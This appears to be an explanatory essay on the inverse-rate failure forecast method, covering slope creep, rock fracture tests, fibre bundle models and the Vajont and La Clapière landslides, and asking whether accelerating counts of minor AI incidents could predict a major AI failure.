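# Can a rising rate of minor AI incidents forecast a major failure? The inverse-rate method for landslides and glaciers, tested on AI incident data

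## The inverse-rate method and the conditions it needs

The inverse-rate method is a way to estimate when a slope, a glacier or a loaded piece of rock will break. In some of these, small movements or cracks come faster and faster before failure. An observer divides one by their rate (the number of events, or the amount of movement, per unit of time), plots the result against the date, and extends the falling line to zero. The date where it reaches zero is the forecast failure time. Engineers also call the method the failure forecast method or, where the rate is a speed, the inverse-velocity method.

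Counts of minor AI incidents have been rising too, and anyone can plot them the same way. If the incidents are accelerating, can one extend the line to predict the date of a major AI failure, one far more harmful than the incidents in the count? Extending a falling line to zero always gives a date, but whether that date means anything depends on what causes the events, so it helps to start with the slopes for which engineers developed the method.

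### From railway slopes to a general relation

In the 1960s M. Saito headed the soil mechanics laboratory of the Japanese railways' research institute. When a slope beside a line began to move, the railway needed to know how soon it would fail, because trains could be slowed or halted only for a limited time. Saito's 1965 paper *Forecasting the Time of Occurrence of a Slope Failure* compared real slopes with soil samples creeping in the laboratory (creep is slow deformation under load). The time a sample took to rupture was close to inversely proportional to its creep rate, though the scatter was large, nearly a factor of four either way. The forecast was still good enough to act on at the Ooigawa line, where a retaining wall 140 metres long started to move in the autumn of 1960. The railway stopped traffic on 13 December, and the middle of the wall collapsed the next day.

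That rule assumed a steady creep rate. In *Forecasting Time of Slope Failure by Tertiary Creep* (1969), Saito proposed that in the last stage, when creep speeds up, the time left before failure is inversely proportional to the current creep rate. The inverse-rate method uses the same relation and adds a plot.

The plot also came from Japan. Fukuzono (1985), in *A Method to Predict the Time of Slope Failure Caused by Rainfall*, built large model slopes of loam and sand, sprinkled them with artificial rain until they collapsed, and measured the surface movement throughout. In the final stage, the logarithm of the acceleration increased linearly with the logarithm of the velocity. The American geologist Barry Voight generalised the rule to volcanoes in 1988. Voight (1989), in *A Relation to Describe Rate-Dependent Material Failure*, then extended it to materials in general, including metals,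 ice, concrete, polymers, rock and soil.

Voight's version of the method can use quantities other than displacement. Voight and Cornelius (1991) applied it to seismic activity in *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time*, and the review by Intrieri, Carlà and Gigli, *Forecasting the time of failure of landslides at slope-scale*, lists the number of fracturing events as a possible observable. Since the method can use a count of events, applying it to a count of AI incidents is a small step.

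### Voight's relation and its solutions

Write r for the rate. Voight's relation is

dr/dt = A · r^α

The speed at which the rate grows equals the rate raised to the power α, multiplied by a constant A. Both A and α come from fitting the data.

Take α = 2 first. The useful step is to ask how the inverse rate, 1/r, changes with time. By the chain rule, d(1/r)/dt = −(1/r²) · dr/dt. Putting A · r² in place of dr/dt cancels the r² and leaves −A. The inverse rate therefore loses the same amount every day, which is to say that it falls in a straight line. Call the date at which it reaches zero t_f. Then

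1/r = A · (t_f − t), or r = 1 / [A · (t_f − t)]

and the rate grows without limit as t approaches t_f. Growth of this kind, infinite at a finite date, is hyperbolic.

With α = 1, the relation becomes dr/dt = A · r, the equation of compound interest. Its solution is exponential growth, r = r₀ · e^(At), where r₀ is the rate at the start. The inverse rate halves at regular intervals, so it approaches zero but never reaches it, and there is no failure time.

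The two differ in principle but can look similar in practice, as an example shows. Suppose a monitored slope produces 10, 12.5, 16.7 and 25 small cracks a day on days 0, 2, 4 and 6. The inverse rates are 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. They fall by 0.01 a day, so a line through them reaches zero on day 10. The table also shows an exponential series with the same first two values.

| Day | Hyperbolic: events a day | Inverse rate | Exponential: events a day | Inverse rate |
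|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.100 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 0.080 | 12.5 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 0.060 | 15.6 | 0.064 |
| 6 | 25 | 0.040 | 19.5 | 0.051 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.020 | 24.4 | 0.041 |

On day 4 the two series differ by about one event a day. Chance alone moves a daily count of sixteen independent events by about four, so nobody could tell the series apart at that point. The exponential series is recognisable because its forecast failure date keeps getting later. A straight line through its latest two points reaches zero on day 10 when drawn on day 2, on day 12 when drawn on day 4, and on day 14 when drawn on day 6, so the forecast failure is always eight days away. Saito saw something similar on a slope above the Soya line in Hokkaido, where the forecast date kept moving in one direction and the slope never failed. He suggested using such drift to recognise slopes that will not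 fail.

For other values of α above 1 the rate still becomes infinite at a finite date, but the inverse rate follows a curve:

1/r = [A · (α − 1) · (t_f − t)]^(1/(α − 1))

If α lies between 1 and 2, the curve flattens as it nears the time axis, and a straight line drawn along it gives a date that is too early. If α exceeds 2, the curve steepens towards the end, and the straight line gives a date that is too late. If α is below 1, the rate grows more slowly than an exponential, so again there is no failure time.

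Most measured exponents are near 2. Those from Fukuzono's model slopes ranged from 1.5 to 2.2. Fukuzono's later *Prediction of Failure Time of a Slope by Reciprocal of Mean Velocity* (1990) covered 90 stages of accelerating deformation in soil, rock, ice and metal. The straight line fitted 52 percent of them, one of the curves with a finite failure date fitted 30 percent, and the exponential fitted 12 percent. The published values in Intrieri and colleagues' table range roughly from 1 to 3, except for four landslides on a cut slope faced with sprayed concrete, whose exponents lie between 0.62 and 0.92. The relation gives no failure date for those four, even though they slid.

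An exponential stretch does not mean the system is safe, because a record can grow exponentially for most of its length and begin to imply a failure date only late on. In Fukuzono's experiments, the exponential pattern never lasted until the collapse but changed shape shortly before it. Intrieri and colleagues also cite studies of volcanoes in which α rose from about 1 to about 2 as fracturing progressed.

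Nobody knows α in advance, and this is the difficulty that Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudoprospective forecasting of failure time*, try to get around. They show that if one keeps redrawing the straight line through the newest data, the successive forecasts themselves move along a straight line towards the true date:

forecast = (α − 1) · t_f + (2 − α) · t

With α = 3 and a failure on day 10, a forecast made on day 0 predicts failure on day 20, one made on day 6 predicts day 14, and one made on day 8 predicts day 12. Extending that trend to the day when the predicted date equals the current date gives day 10, without needing to know α. This worked on synthetic data and rock specimens, and it came within two days of the correct date for a volcano. All of these tests used records of failures that had already happened, fed in step by step.

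That limitation applies to the whole field. Intrieri and colleagues found that the method was seldom used for prospective forecasts, which are issued before the event, as opposed to retrospective ones, which are fitted afterwards. In *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena* (2011), Bell, Naylor and colleagues noted that the method was routinely applied in hindsight but that its performance had never been formally evaluated. Retrospective testing makes the method look more reliable than it is, because an analyst who starts from known collapses leaves out the slopes that sped up and then stopped.

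No slope actually reaches an infinite rate. In *Towards Landslide Predictions*, Sornette, Helmstetter and colleagues interpret it as the point where slow creep becomes a full slide, which is governed by different physics. Voight placed failure at a large but finite rate, which makes the predicted date slightly earlier. For a slope, this difference is usually small compared with the other errors.

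### Waiting times and sizes

The relation can also be written in terms of waiting times, the intervals between events. The expected wait is one divided by the rate. For α = 2 it equals A · (t_f − t), so it is proportional to the time left. In the ten-day example A is 0.01, so the expected wait is one percent of the remaining time, which is 2.4 hours on day 0, 58 minutes on day 6 and 14 minutes on day 9. Each wait is on average about one percent shorter than the one before, and waits that shrink by a fixed proportion add up to a finite total. When the rate grows exponentially, the waits also shrink, but by a smaller proportion each time, and their sum has no limit.

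Saito's 1969 formula exploits this directly. Take three moments t₁, t₂ and t₃ with equal amounts of movement, or equal numbers of events, between them. Then

t_f = (t₂² − t₁ · t₃) / (2t₂ − t₁ − t₃)

In the example, the first 51 events take 4 days and the next 51 take 2.4 days. The three moments are therefore days 0, 4 and 6.4, and the formula gives 16/1.6, or day 10 again. Real waits vary widely around their average, so a handful of events is too few for the method.

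Estimating how large events are requires the size distribution, a count of events of each size, because size can't be inferred from the rate or the wait. The distribution is often close to a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size divides the number of events of at least that size by the same factor. That factor is ten if the exponent is 1 and a hundred if it is 2, so a low exponent means that large events are comparatively common.

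The inverse-rate method is easy to confuse with forecasting from a size distribution, which also uses small events to predict large ones. If the number of events doubles while the mix of sizes stays the same, the expected number of large events doubles too. This gives the odds of a large event but not its date. It applies to a thousand unconnected sources as well as to one, provided the power law extends to sizes that nobody has yet observed. The inverse-rate method instead predicts when a particular body will break, and that final break need not fit the size distribution of the small cracks.

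### Five conditions

The date when the inverse-rate line reaches zero is the date of a real failure only if five conditions hold. The events must come from one body with one final failure. Small events must make further ones more likely. The load must be steady, and nobody must repair the damage. Detection must stay constant. The small events must share a mechanism with the final failure.

The first condition is that the events come from one body, because the mathematics contains a single failure time, t_f. This is the single-rupture assumption, and a good fit does not establish it. Suppose surveyors watch a hundred slopes, each shedding a stone a month for its own local reasons, and add more slopes every month. The total count accelerates. With the right schedule of additions, the inverse rate falls in a straight line, though no slope is any nearer to collapse. Dividing the count by exposure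 (the number of slopes watched or, for software, the number of runs, users or hours) would reveal a constant risk. Without a single body, the forecast gives a date on which nothing in particular is due to break. The shape of the curve is only weak evidence of a single body, since *Gravity-Driven Instabilities* (Faillettaz, Sornette and Funk, 2009) mentions that researchers have found analogous behaviour in financial crashes and in the growth of economies and populations.

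Feedback between events makes the curve run away. Since r is the number of events per day, dividing Voight's relation by r shows how much each event adds to the rate: A · r^(α − 1). With α = 2, each event raises the rate by a fixed percentage, which is one percent in the worked example. If each event instead adds a fixed amount (α = 1), the growth is only exponential. The cause of the feedback is well understood in brittle rock. Intrieri and colleagues explain that a longer crack concentrates more stress at its tip and so grows faster. Sliding can also produce feedback. Sornette and colleagues modelled a landslide as a block on an incline whose friction depends on its speed and on the state of the surfaces in contact. The block can run away along the α = 2 curve if friction weakens with speed, but if friction strengthens with speed, it may accelerate for a while and then settle into steady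 sliding. If events do not promote further events, the rise lasts only as long as some outside cause drives it, and the forecast date can pass without a failure.

Voight stated the relation for roughly constant stress and temperature. *Guidelines on the use of inverse velocity method* (Carlà, Intrieri and colleagues, 2017) notes that these conditions rarely hold on real slopes, because rain, groundwater, snowmelt and human activity all change how fast a slope moves. Saito described a slope under which engineers were digging a tunnel for the New Tokaido railway line. When 150 millimetres of rain fell in three hours, the strain rate reached a level at which the slope might have failed in about a day. Then the rain stopped, and the strain rate dropped quickly. Repairs also slow a slope, and Fukuzono noted that the inverse-rate line turns upwards when stabilisation works take hold. The line cannot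 predict repairs or changes in load, so failure comes later than forecast, or not at all, if the load falls or the slope is repaired, and sooner if the load suddenly increases.

Researchers disagree about how strict this condition is. Intrieri and colleagues argue that forecasts can succeed while outside forces are acting, and Fukuzono's model slopes, which failed under artificial rain, support this. *A relation to predict the failure* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2016) derives a more general law that reduces to Voight's when stress rises at a constant rate. The method may therefore tolerate a steadily rising load, but it is much harder to apply when people deliberately reduce the load whenever they notice trouble.

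The method needs constant detection because it uses the recorded rate in place of the true one. Suppose a slope produces a steady 25 cracks a day, but better instruments raise the share detected from 40 percent to 50, then 67, then 100. The recorded rate rises from 10 events a day to 12.5, 16.7 and then 25. These are the same numbers as in the worked example, so the method again forecasts failure on day 10, even though only detection has changed. Using a rate per unit of exposure would not correct this error, since the slope and the hours of observation stayed the same.

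Finally, the small events have to belong to the process that ends in the failure. Carlà and colleagues restrict the method to slopes that fail by accelerating creep and exclude sudden brittle and structural failures, which can happen without the slow movement that the method measures. Movement can also accelerate without ending in a collapse. In March 2018 the Marano landslide in Italy, an earth flow of about 0.7 million cubic metres, sped up after prolonged rain, and Intrieri and colleagues tracked it by radar. The inverse velocity fell in a good straight line (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) that reached zero at about 22:15 on 11 March. Around that time the flow reached its top speed of about 2.3 metres a day. It then held that speed, and by 13 March it was slowing to almost nothing. Intrieri and colleagues regard such a surge as equivalent to a collapse for public safety, since an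 earth flow that suddenly speeds up can cause severe damage, but a forecast that the hillside would collapse at that hour would have been wrong.

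## Rock samples and fibre bundles broken in the laboratory

A rock sample in a testing machine meets the five conditions better than any hillside. It is a single body that breaks once, the machine controls the load, nobody repairs the damage, the sensors stay in place, and the final fracture grows from the small cracks they record. Laboratory forecasts should therefore come close to the best the inverse-rate method can do. But even when 90% of a sample's life has passed, the typical random error is more than half of the remaining time.

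### Acoustic-emission tests

When a crack opens in a stiff material, it releases elastic energy, some of it as a high-frequency sound wave called an acoustic emission. Sensors on the sample or the press pick up these emissions, and software logs each signal above a set threshold as one event, with its time and amplitude. A creep test holds the load constant, while a compression test usually squeezes the sample at a constant speed, so the stress keeps rising until the sample fails.

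Bunger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Emission Cascade Predicting Progression to Failure of Rock and Bone*, reanalysed six creep tests on granite beams, each about 13 centimetres long and 2.5 centimetres square. Each beam rested on two rods while a third pressed down on its middle, and ten sensors recorded the cracking. The peak stress differed little between beams, from 16.3 to 19.1 megapascals, yet one beam lasted 35 seconds and another about 50 hours. In all six, the rate of cracking events fell for roughly the first 40 percent of the beam's life, so the first third of the record alone would have suggested that the beam was stabilising. The rate then climbed slowly and surged at the end, while the cracks gathered around the plane where the beam later broke.

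The constant load matters because, under a changing load, the event rate reflects the loading as well as the weakening of the rock. Bunger and colleagues point out that most earlier attempts to forecast rock failure from acoustic emissions used a changing load.

### How one break loads the rest

The feedback in these tests comes from stress redistribution. An open crack cannot carry tension, so the material around it takes over the load. Neighbouring spots that were already close to breaking may then crack too and pass on their load.

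Physicists study this process with the fibre bundle model, which consists of N parallel fibres clamped at both ends. Each fibre stretches elastically until the load on it reaches a randomly chosen strength, and then it snaps. In the simplest version, called equal load sharing, the surviving fibres divide a broken fibre's load equally.

Let the strengths be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let x be the load on each surviving fibre. All fibres weaker than x have gone, so N · (1 − x) remain, and the bundle carries a total load of

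F = N · x · (1 − x)

This total peaks at x = 1/2. As the weight on the bundle slowly increases, the bundle holds until half the fibres have broken, and then the rest break at once.

The strength of the feedback is the average number of further fibres that one break brings down directly. Call it a. A fibre that snaps at load x drops that load onto N · (1 − x) survivors, so each of them receives an extra x / [N · (1 − x)]. Since there are N fibres per unit of strength, the number of survivors too weak for the extra load is on average

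a = x / (1 − x)

Those fibres shed their load as well, so a burst contains 1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a) fibres on average. Every burst dies out as long as a is below 1, and the bundle collapses when a reaches 1.

| Total load, as share of the maximum | Fibres already broken | Further breaks per break (a) | Average burst size | Bursts per step of load (start = 1) | Fibres broken per step of load (start = 1) |
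|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 96% | 40% | 0.67 | 3 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 99% | 45% | 0.82 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 99.96% | 49% | 0.96 | 25.5 | 2.0 | 50 |

The last two columns matter for anyone who counts events. If the load rises steadily, the number of fibres that break each day grows without limit, in proportion to 1/√(t_f − t), which is Voight's relation with α = 3. The number of bursts each day only doubles. Nearly all of the acceleration is in the size of the bursts, so a count that gives every burst the same weight barely shows it. A tally that counts each AI incident report as one could likewise miss an acceleration that was mainly in the size of incidents, even if incidents did set off further incidents.

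Real granite behaves somewhat like this. Bunger and colleagues tried both the cumulative number of events and the cumulative acoustic energy, and the energy followed Voight's relation more clearly and gave better forecasts. But energy fluctuates much more than a count does. Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues (2015) explain in *Heterogeneity* that this is why volcanologists mostly use event rates.

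### Why large bursts become common near collapse

Pradhan, Hansen and Hemmer (2005), in *Crossover Behavior in Burst Avalanches of Fiber Bundles*, worked out how the mix of burst sizes changes as the bundle nears collapse. Take all the bursts from first loading to collapse. The number of bursts of exactly Δ fibres then falls off as Δ^(−5/2), so a tenfold larger burst is about 316 times rarer. If an observer starts recording only shortly before collapse, the number falls off as Δ^(−3/2), and a tenfold larger burst is only about 32 times rarer. (For bursts of at least a given size, the exponents are 3/2 and 1/2.)

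One formula covers both cases. If recording starts when the load per fibre is x₀, the number of bursts of size Δ is proportional to

Δ^(−5/2) · (1 − e^(−Δ/Δ_c)), with Δ_c = 1 / [8 · (1/2 − x₀)²]

For bursts much larger than Δ_c, the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent remains 5/2. For much smaller bursts, the bracket is close to Δ/Δ_c, and the extra factor of Δ reduces the exponent to 3/2. The crossover size Δ_c is 12.5 fibres if recording starts at x₀ = 0.40, 50 fibres at 0.45 and 1,250 at 0.49.

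At a fixed load, burst sizes in the bundle follow the 3/2 law up to a cutoff, beyond which bursts are very rare. The cutoff grows as collapse approaches, because a gets closer to 1 and the chains of breaks run longer. A burst of size Δ therefore has a fair chance of happening only in the last stretch of loading, after the cutoff has passed Δ. The length of this stretch is proportional to Δ^(−1/2). Within it, the share of breaking fibres that start a burst of their own, 1 − a, is also proportional to Δ^(−1/2). Together, these two factors raise the exponent from 3/2 to 5/2 for the whole history. An observer who starts late misses the many small bursts of the early stages and so sees the 3/2 law.

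Pradhan and colleagues use a random walk to derive the same 3/2 exponent at the collapse point. They order the fibres from weakest to strongest and consider the total load at which each would snap. Near collapse, this load fluctuates from fibre to fibre with no average trend, and a burst lasts until the load exceeds its previous high. In a random walk of this kind, the lengths of these bursts follow the 3/2 law.

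Their simulations of 10,000 bundles with 50,000 fibres each show the change in slope. It also appears in a network of electrical fuses, where the remaining fuses do not share a blown fuse's current equally. In a grid of 100 by 100, an average of 2,097 fuses blew before the network failed. The exponent was 3 whether the count covered all bursts or only those after the first 1,000 fuses had blown. It fell to 2 when the count covered only bursts after the first 2,090, when on average seven more fuses would blow before the network failed.

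Pradhan and colleagues call the change a signal of imminent failure that does not depend on rare events. In the fuse network, however, the change came so late that a single run produced only a handful of bursts for measuring it, and the researchers had to pool 300 networks. Larger systems give more data, and *Rupture processes in fiber bundle models* shows both exponents in a single simulated bundle of ten million fibres.

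### Crack sizes and waiting times in real rock

Researchers usually describe the size distribution of real cracks with a b-value, a measure borrowed from the study of earthquakes. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of size, and events become 10^b times rarer with each increase of one magnitude. A falling b-value therefore means that a growing share of the cracks are large, as in the fibre bundle near collapse.

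The review *Rupture by damage accumulation in rocks* (2007) credits Christopher Scholz with observing in 1968 that the b-value falls before a rock reaches its peak stress. *Evaluation on characterization of acoustic emission of brittle rocks* (2021) describes a compression test on shale that showed this pattern. The b-value started at about 1.54 and stayed level at first, then rose slowly, fluctuated, and dropped suddenly when the sample had shortened by 0.67 percent. It was falling steeply as the shale reached its peak strength and the cracks joined up.

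A change in the b-value is more informative than its level. In *Scaling and universality in rock fracture*, Davidsen, Stanchits and Dresen found b-values from 1.1 to 1.9 in different experiments on sandstone, granite and basalt. A single reading of 1.2 could therefore come from a rock about to break or from one whose b-value is always around 1.2.

The same experiments provide the clearest evidence on waiting times between events. Davidsen and colleagues took stretches of steady activity from tests on five rocks under three kinds of loading, and divided each waiting time by the average for its stretch. The rescaled waiting times θ followed nearly the same distribution, proportional to θ^(−0.2) · e^(−θ/1.4). The distribution stayed the same when the event rate changed a hundredfold and when the researchers counted only the louder events. It also matched the waiting times in a set of earthquakes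 from southern California.

This result is discouraging for forecasting. If the distribution of waiting times always has the same shape, only their average can signal approaching failure, and that average is just the inverse of the event rate. The standard deviation of the fitted distribution is slightly larger than its mean, so an observer needs about 125 waits to estimate the average to within ten percent. Davidsen and colleagues also found that the length of one wait did not help predict the next.

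Even with fixed sensors, the share of events detected can change. The software in these experiments located only the first event in any 100-microsecond window, so it undercounted when cracks came in quick succession. Undercounting is most likely shortly before failure, when the rate matters most.

### Uniform and disordered materials

A material with many flaws gives more warning than a flawless one. To test this, Vasseur and colleagues heated glass beads in crucibles for 1 to 32 hours, fusing them into cylinders with 0 to 45 percent pore space. They then compressed the cylinders at about 550 °C until they broke. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to the acoustic events from the first 90 percent of each test and compared the predicted failure time with the real one.

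The predictions were fairly good for samples with more than 20 percent pore space. Denser samples failed earlier than predicted, and the error could exceed the entire duration of the test, so a forecaster might have expected a sample to last more than twice as long as it did. The denser samples also produced fewer events, and these were described relatively well by an exponential curve, which does not give a failure time.

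How far a crack can run explains this. Pores concentrate stress, so cracks start at many of them, but each crack soon reaches another pore and stops. Damage builds up in many small steps that the sensors can record. Dense glass has few places where a crack can start, so the stress rises with little cracking until one starts, which may then run straight through the sample. The b-values fit this account. In porous samples they fell from above 2 in the first half of the record to about 1 in the second, while in dense samples they stayed between 0.5 and 1.

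*Does an inter-flaw length control the accuracy of rupture forecasting* (Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern in sandstone, limestone and welded volcanic debris. Forecasts were accurate if the cracks were long enough to bridge the gap between neighbouring pores when the sample failed. Samples with wider gaps broke suddenly and earlier than forecast, and at three percent porosity the predicted life was about twice the real one. The researchers could correct this error using the pore spacing, but they tested the correction on the same samples they had used to derive it. They also doubt that pore spacing governs the failure of a volcano or a fault, where larger flaws probably matter more.

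A record with few small events is thus poor evidence of safety, because the materials that break most abruptly also produce the fewest small events beforehand. *Effect of the loading condition on the statistics of crackling noise* (Szuszik, Main and Kun, 2023) summarises earlier experiments in which precursors were clearer in small samples and under fast loading, while slow loading led to more sudden failure. Hillsides are large and their load usually changes slowly, so their precursors may be less clear than those of laboratory samples.

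### Record-breaking bursts

More disorder helps forecasting only up to a point. In *Record statistics of bursts signals the onset of acceleration towards failure*, Kádár, Pál and Kun (2020) simulated bundles of five million fibres that share the load equally, in which a few fibres can be far stronger than the rest. If fibre strength has no upper limit, these strong fibres keep stopping the bursts, and *a*, the number of further breaks per break, stays constant below 1 instead of rising. The bursts then continue at a steady level until the last fibre breaks, with no acceleration to detect.

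Kádár and colleagues looked for the moment when acceleration begins in cases where disorder is neither too low nor too high. They used only record bursts, those larger than every burst before them. In a series with no trend, the nth burst has a 1-in-n chance of being a record. The expected number of records is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, or about 7.5 in the first 1,000 bursts and 9.8 in the first 10,000. Each record tends to stand for longer than the one before.

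In the simulated bundles, records at first became rarer in this way. Later they were broken more and more often, because each fibre that broke was causing more of the others to break. The longest-standing record marked the turning point. In one pair of runs with similar numbers of bursts, the accelerating bundle produced 22 records and the steady one only 4. The turning point was visible in single runs as well as in averages over 6,000 bundles.

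This method has an advantage over an event count because it uses the order of the bursts and ignores when they happen. If events become more frequent but the mix of sizes stays the same, records keep to the slow schedule, even if the events come from a growing number of separate bundles. A rise in exposure, which can mislead the inverse-rate method, would therefore not by itself look like the start of an acceleration.

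The method needs a reliable measure of size, and it gives no failure date. An observer can recognise the longest-standing record only after later ones have been broken more quickly, so part of the warning time has already passed. Kádár and colleagues suggest applying the method to acoustic and seismic data, but their evidence comes from simulations.

### Exponents other than 2

In compression tests on granite and marble, Hao and colleagues found that α usually lies between 2 and 3. In this range, extending the inverse rate as a straight line overestimates the time left by a factor of α − 1, which is at most 2. The error is smaller in three of their laboratory examples, where the estimated time left is 27 percent too long for a creep-relaxation test (α = 2.27), 9 percent for a compression test on basalt (α = 2.09), and 6 percent for a creep test (α = 2.06).

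These errors all make the forecast late, and a late forecast is more dangerous than an early one. The sandstone, limestone, volcanic debris and glass samples also had exponents above 2. The equal-load-sharing bundle has an α of 3, which is at the top of the range.

Hao and colleagues offer a simple safeguard, which is to plot the square of the inverse rate as well as the inverse rate itself and extend both lines to zero. The line for the square gives half as much remaining time as the ordinary line. For any α between 2 and 3, the actual failure falls between the two predicted times. With ten hours left and α = 2.27, the two lines give about 6.3 and 12.7 hours, which is a wide interval.

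### How large the errors are

Vasseur and colleagues, relying on an earlier analysis by Andrew Bell and others, put the typical random error of a forecast at about 6 percent of the sample's total life in either direction. This assumes that the hyperbolic curve is the right one for the material and is fitted when 90 percent of the sample's life has passed. For a sample that will last 100 minutes, a forecast made at minute 90 would typically put failure between minutes 94 and 106, so the forecaster would expect 4 to 16 more minutes when 10 remain.

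Forecasts made earlier in a test are less accurate. *Forecasting Multiphase Magma Failure at the Laboratory Scale Using Acoustic Emission Data* (Vasseur, Wadsworth and Dingwell, 2018) uses 42 compression tests, with the last part of each record hidden to imitate real-time forecasting. For porous samples, the error stayed small if the fit included at least 80 percent of the record for fused glass, or 90 percent for volcanic debris. With less than that, the error grew quickly, and porous samples became harder to forecast than dense ones. Leaving out the beginning of the record increased the error much less. In practice, nobody can tell when 80 percent of the record has been collected, because that requires knowing when the sample will break.

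The granite beams did somewhat better. Bunger and colleagues report accurate forecasts over the last 30 percent of each beam's life, which would be about ten seconds for the shortest-lived beam and fifteen hours for the longest-lived. They also analysed two fractures in a human cadaver skull, which they had thinned with a drill and held in a surgical head clamp. Acoustic emissions gave 30 to 70 seconds of warning, enough for a surgical team to react. Both analyses used existing recordings, and they chose the two skull fractures because each came some time after the last increase in load.

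Laboratory tests also reveal little about false alarms. The machine usually keeps loading the sample until it breaks, so almost every acceleration in the data ends in failure. However, *Experimental evidence of accelerated seismic release without critical failure in acoustic emissions* (2018) documents compressed nanoporous materials in which acoustic activity accelerated without a critical failure.

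Some researchers try to predict failure before the acceleration begins. One approach uses the moment when a creeping sample deforms most slowly, which tends to come at a fixed fraction of the sample's lifetime. *Prediction of creep failure time using machine learning* (2020) notes that a single noisy record often has no clear minimum in the deformation rate, and that researchers can use the minimum only after it has passed.

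The earliest forecasts come from Verano-Espitia, Mäkinen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Prediction of Creep Failure via Bayesian Inference of Evolving Barriers*. They stretched 39 sheets of paper under constant load until they tore, and compared two ways of predicting the failure time. Both were Bayesian, meaning they started with a range of plausible values and narrowed it as data arrived. The first used the stretching of the sheet, which was slowest at about 83 percent of the lifetime, and its forecasts became useful only when about 10 percent of the lifetime was left. In one sheet, a brief spike halfway through its life made failure look imminent.

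The second method used the times of the acoustic events. In the example that Verano-Espitia and colleagues show in detail, its prediction was roughly right after only 10 percent of the sheet's life, before any acceleration had begun. The method relies on the fact that sheets whose first cracks come early also tend to tear early. Roughly speaking, it extends the pace of the first events until the count reaches the number that a sheet normally produces before it tears, which the researchers set at about 250. Doubling that number made the predicted lifetimes somewhat too long, and halving it made them much too short. The right number depends on the sensors and the detection threshold as well as on the paper, so the researchers recommend preliminary tests on the same material with the same equipment.

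## Rock slopes: Vajont, La Clapière, Preonzo and Veslemannen

A hillside is a harder test for the inverse-rate method than a sample in a press, because the load on a hillside varies. Rain, melting snow and, in one case, the water in a reservoir kept changing the forces on the four slopes described here. Each slope sped up and slowed down again at least twice, and three eventually collapsed. Surveyors measured how far the ground moved instead of counting cracks, so the rate in this section is the speed of the ground.

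### Vajont, 1963

On 9 October 1963, about 270 million cubic metres of rock slid off Monte Toc in the Italian Alps into the reservoir behind the new Vajont dam. The wave overtopped the dam and killed between 2,000 and 2,500 people in the valley below.

The engineers at Vajont had known for three years that the slope was moving, but they did not expect it to collapse so fast. Petley (2008), in *The Vaiont (Vajont) landslide of 1963*, describes a two-kilometre crack that opened above the reservoir during the first filling in 1960. The engineers decided they could not stop the slide but thought they could control its speed by raising and lowering the water level, and their first two attempts supported this view.

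| Filling | Greatest water depth | Speed at high water | After lowering the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 180 m | at least 3.5 cm a day | under 0.1 cm a day at 135 m |
| 1961–62 | 235 m | 1.2 cm a day | effectively zero at 185 m |
| 1963 | 245 m | up to 3.5 cm a day | up to 20 cm a day at 235 m, then collapse |

Voight claimed in 1988 that a straight line through the inverse speeds could have predicted the date of the Vajont collapse more than ten days ahead. Sornette and colleagues tested this by hiding the end of the 70-day record and forecasting from the rest. From about 20 days before the collapse, a model based on sliding friction gave dates within a few days of the actual one at all four survey markers. The straight line did about as well over the last ten days, but its earlier forecasts were too late. The friction model's forecasts also tended to move later as new readings came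 in. Saito had taken such drift as a sign that a slope will not fail, so his rule could have wrongly suggested that this one would hold.

This test assumed that the slope would collapse. Only an unstable slope has a failure date, so Sornette and colleagues used the best unstable fit even where a stable one matched the data better. They also started from the 70 days in which the acceleration was clear and left out the two earlier cycles.

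The changing water level further weakens the claim as a description of what a forecaster could have done. According to Helmstetter, Sornette and colleagues, in *Slider-Block Friction Model for Landslides*, the engineers began lowering the water for the last time on 26 September. Anyone who drew the line on 29 September, ten days before the collapse, would have been weighing it against a remedy that had started three days earlier and had worked twice before.

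Lowering the reservoir, which was meant as a remedy, may even have done harm. When a reservoir's level falls quickly, water trapped in the rock behind it pushes outwards as it drains. According to a summary on the American Geophysical Union's landslide blog (AGU, 2016), Wolter and colleagues think that repeated, rapid lowering probably triggered the slide. *Know, that mountain*, in Scientific American, notes that heavy rain from August to October added to the load. The inverse speed still fell in a roughly straight line, so this can happen even under a changing load, though the line would have been hard to trust at the time.

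### La Clapière and the two kinds of sliding

La Clapière is a mass of about 50 million cubic metres of rock above the Tinée valley in the French Alps. It moved half a metre a year in the 1950s and 1.5 metres a year by the late 1970s. Surveyors measured it every month from 1982. Its speed rose each spring with the snowmelt and again after autumn rain. It peaked at about 30 millimetres a day until 1985, but reached 90 millimetres a day in October 1987.

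Analysts plotted the inverse of the slope's speed and extended the line to zero. Helmstetter and colleagues report that this method predicted collapse in 1988 or 1989 for the south-eastern part and in 1990 for the upper north-western part. Another forecast, which assumed that speed would grow exponentially up to a chosen critical value, also predicted collapse between 1988 and 1990. Instead, the slope slowed to about a sixth of its peak speed and did not collapse.

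To explain why one slope ran away and the other did not, Helmstetter and colleagues borrowed a friction law from earthquake research. It supplies the equations behind the sliding-block model from the first section, with v for the block's speed and θ for the state of the surfaces in contact, which one can think of as the age of the contacts:

friction = μ₀ + a · ln(v/v₀) + b · ln(θ/θ₀)

Here a and b are properties of the material, and μ₀ is the friction at a reference speed v₀ and state θ₀. Faster sliding meets more resistance (the a term), and older contacts grip better (the b term). Contacts age as time passes, while sliding replaces them with fresh ones:

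dθ/dt = 1 − θ · v/D

The 1 stands for ageing and the second term for wear. D is roughly the distance the block must slide to renew its contacts.

The slope's angle is constant, so the friction on the block must also stay constant as it creeps. If the contacts weaken, the block must speed up until the a term offsets the loss. Therefore v is proportional to θ^(−m), where m = b/a, and the wear term is proportional to θ^(1−m).

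Suppose wear is outpacing ageing, so θ is falling and the block is speeding up. If m is above 1, the wear term grows as θ falls, so θ reaches zero in a finite time and the speed follows Voight's relation with α = 2. If m is below 1, the wear term shrinks as θ falls until ageing balances it, and the block settles at a constant speed.

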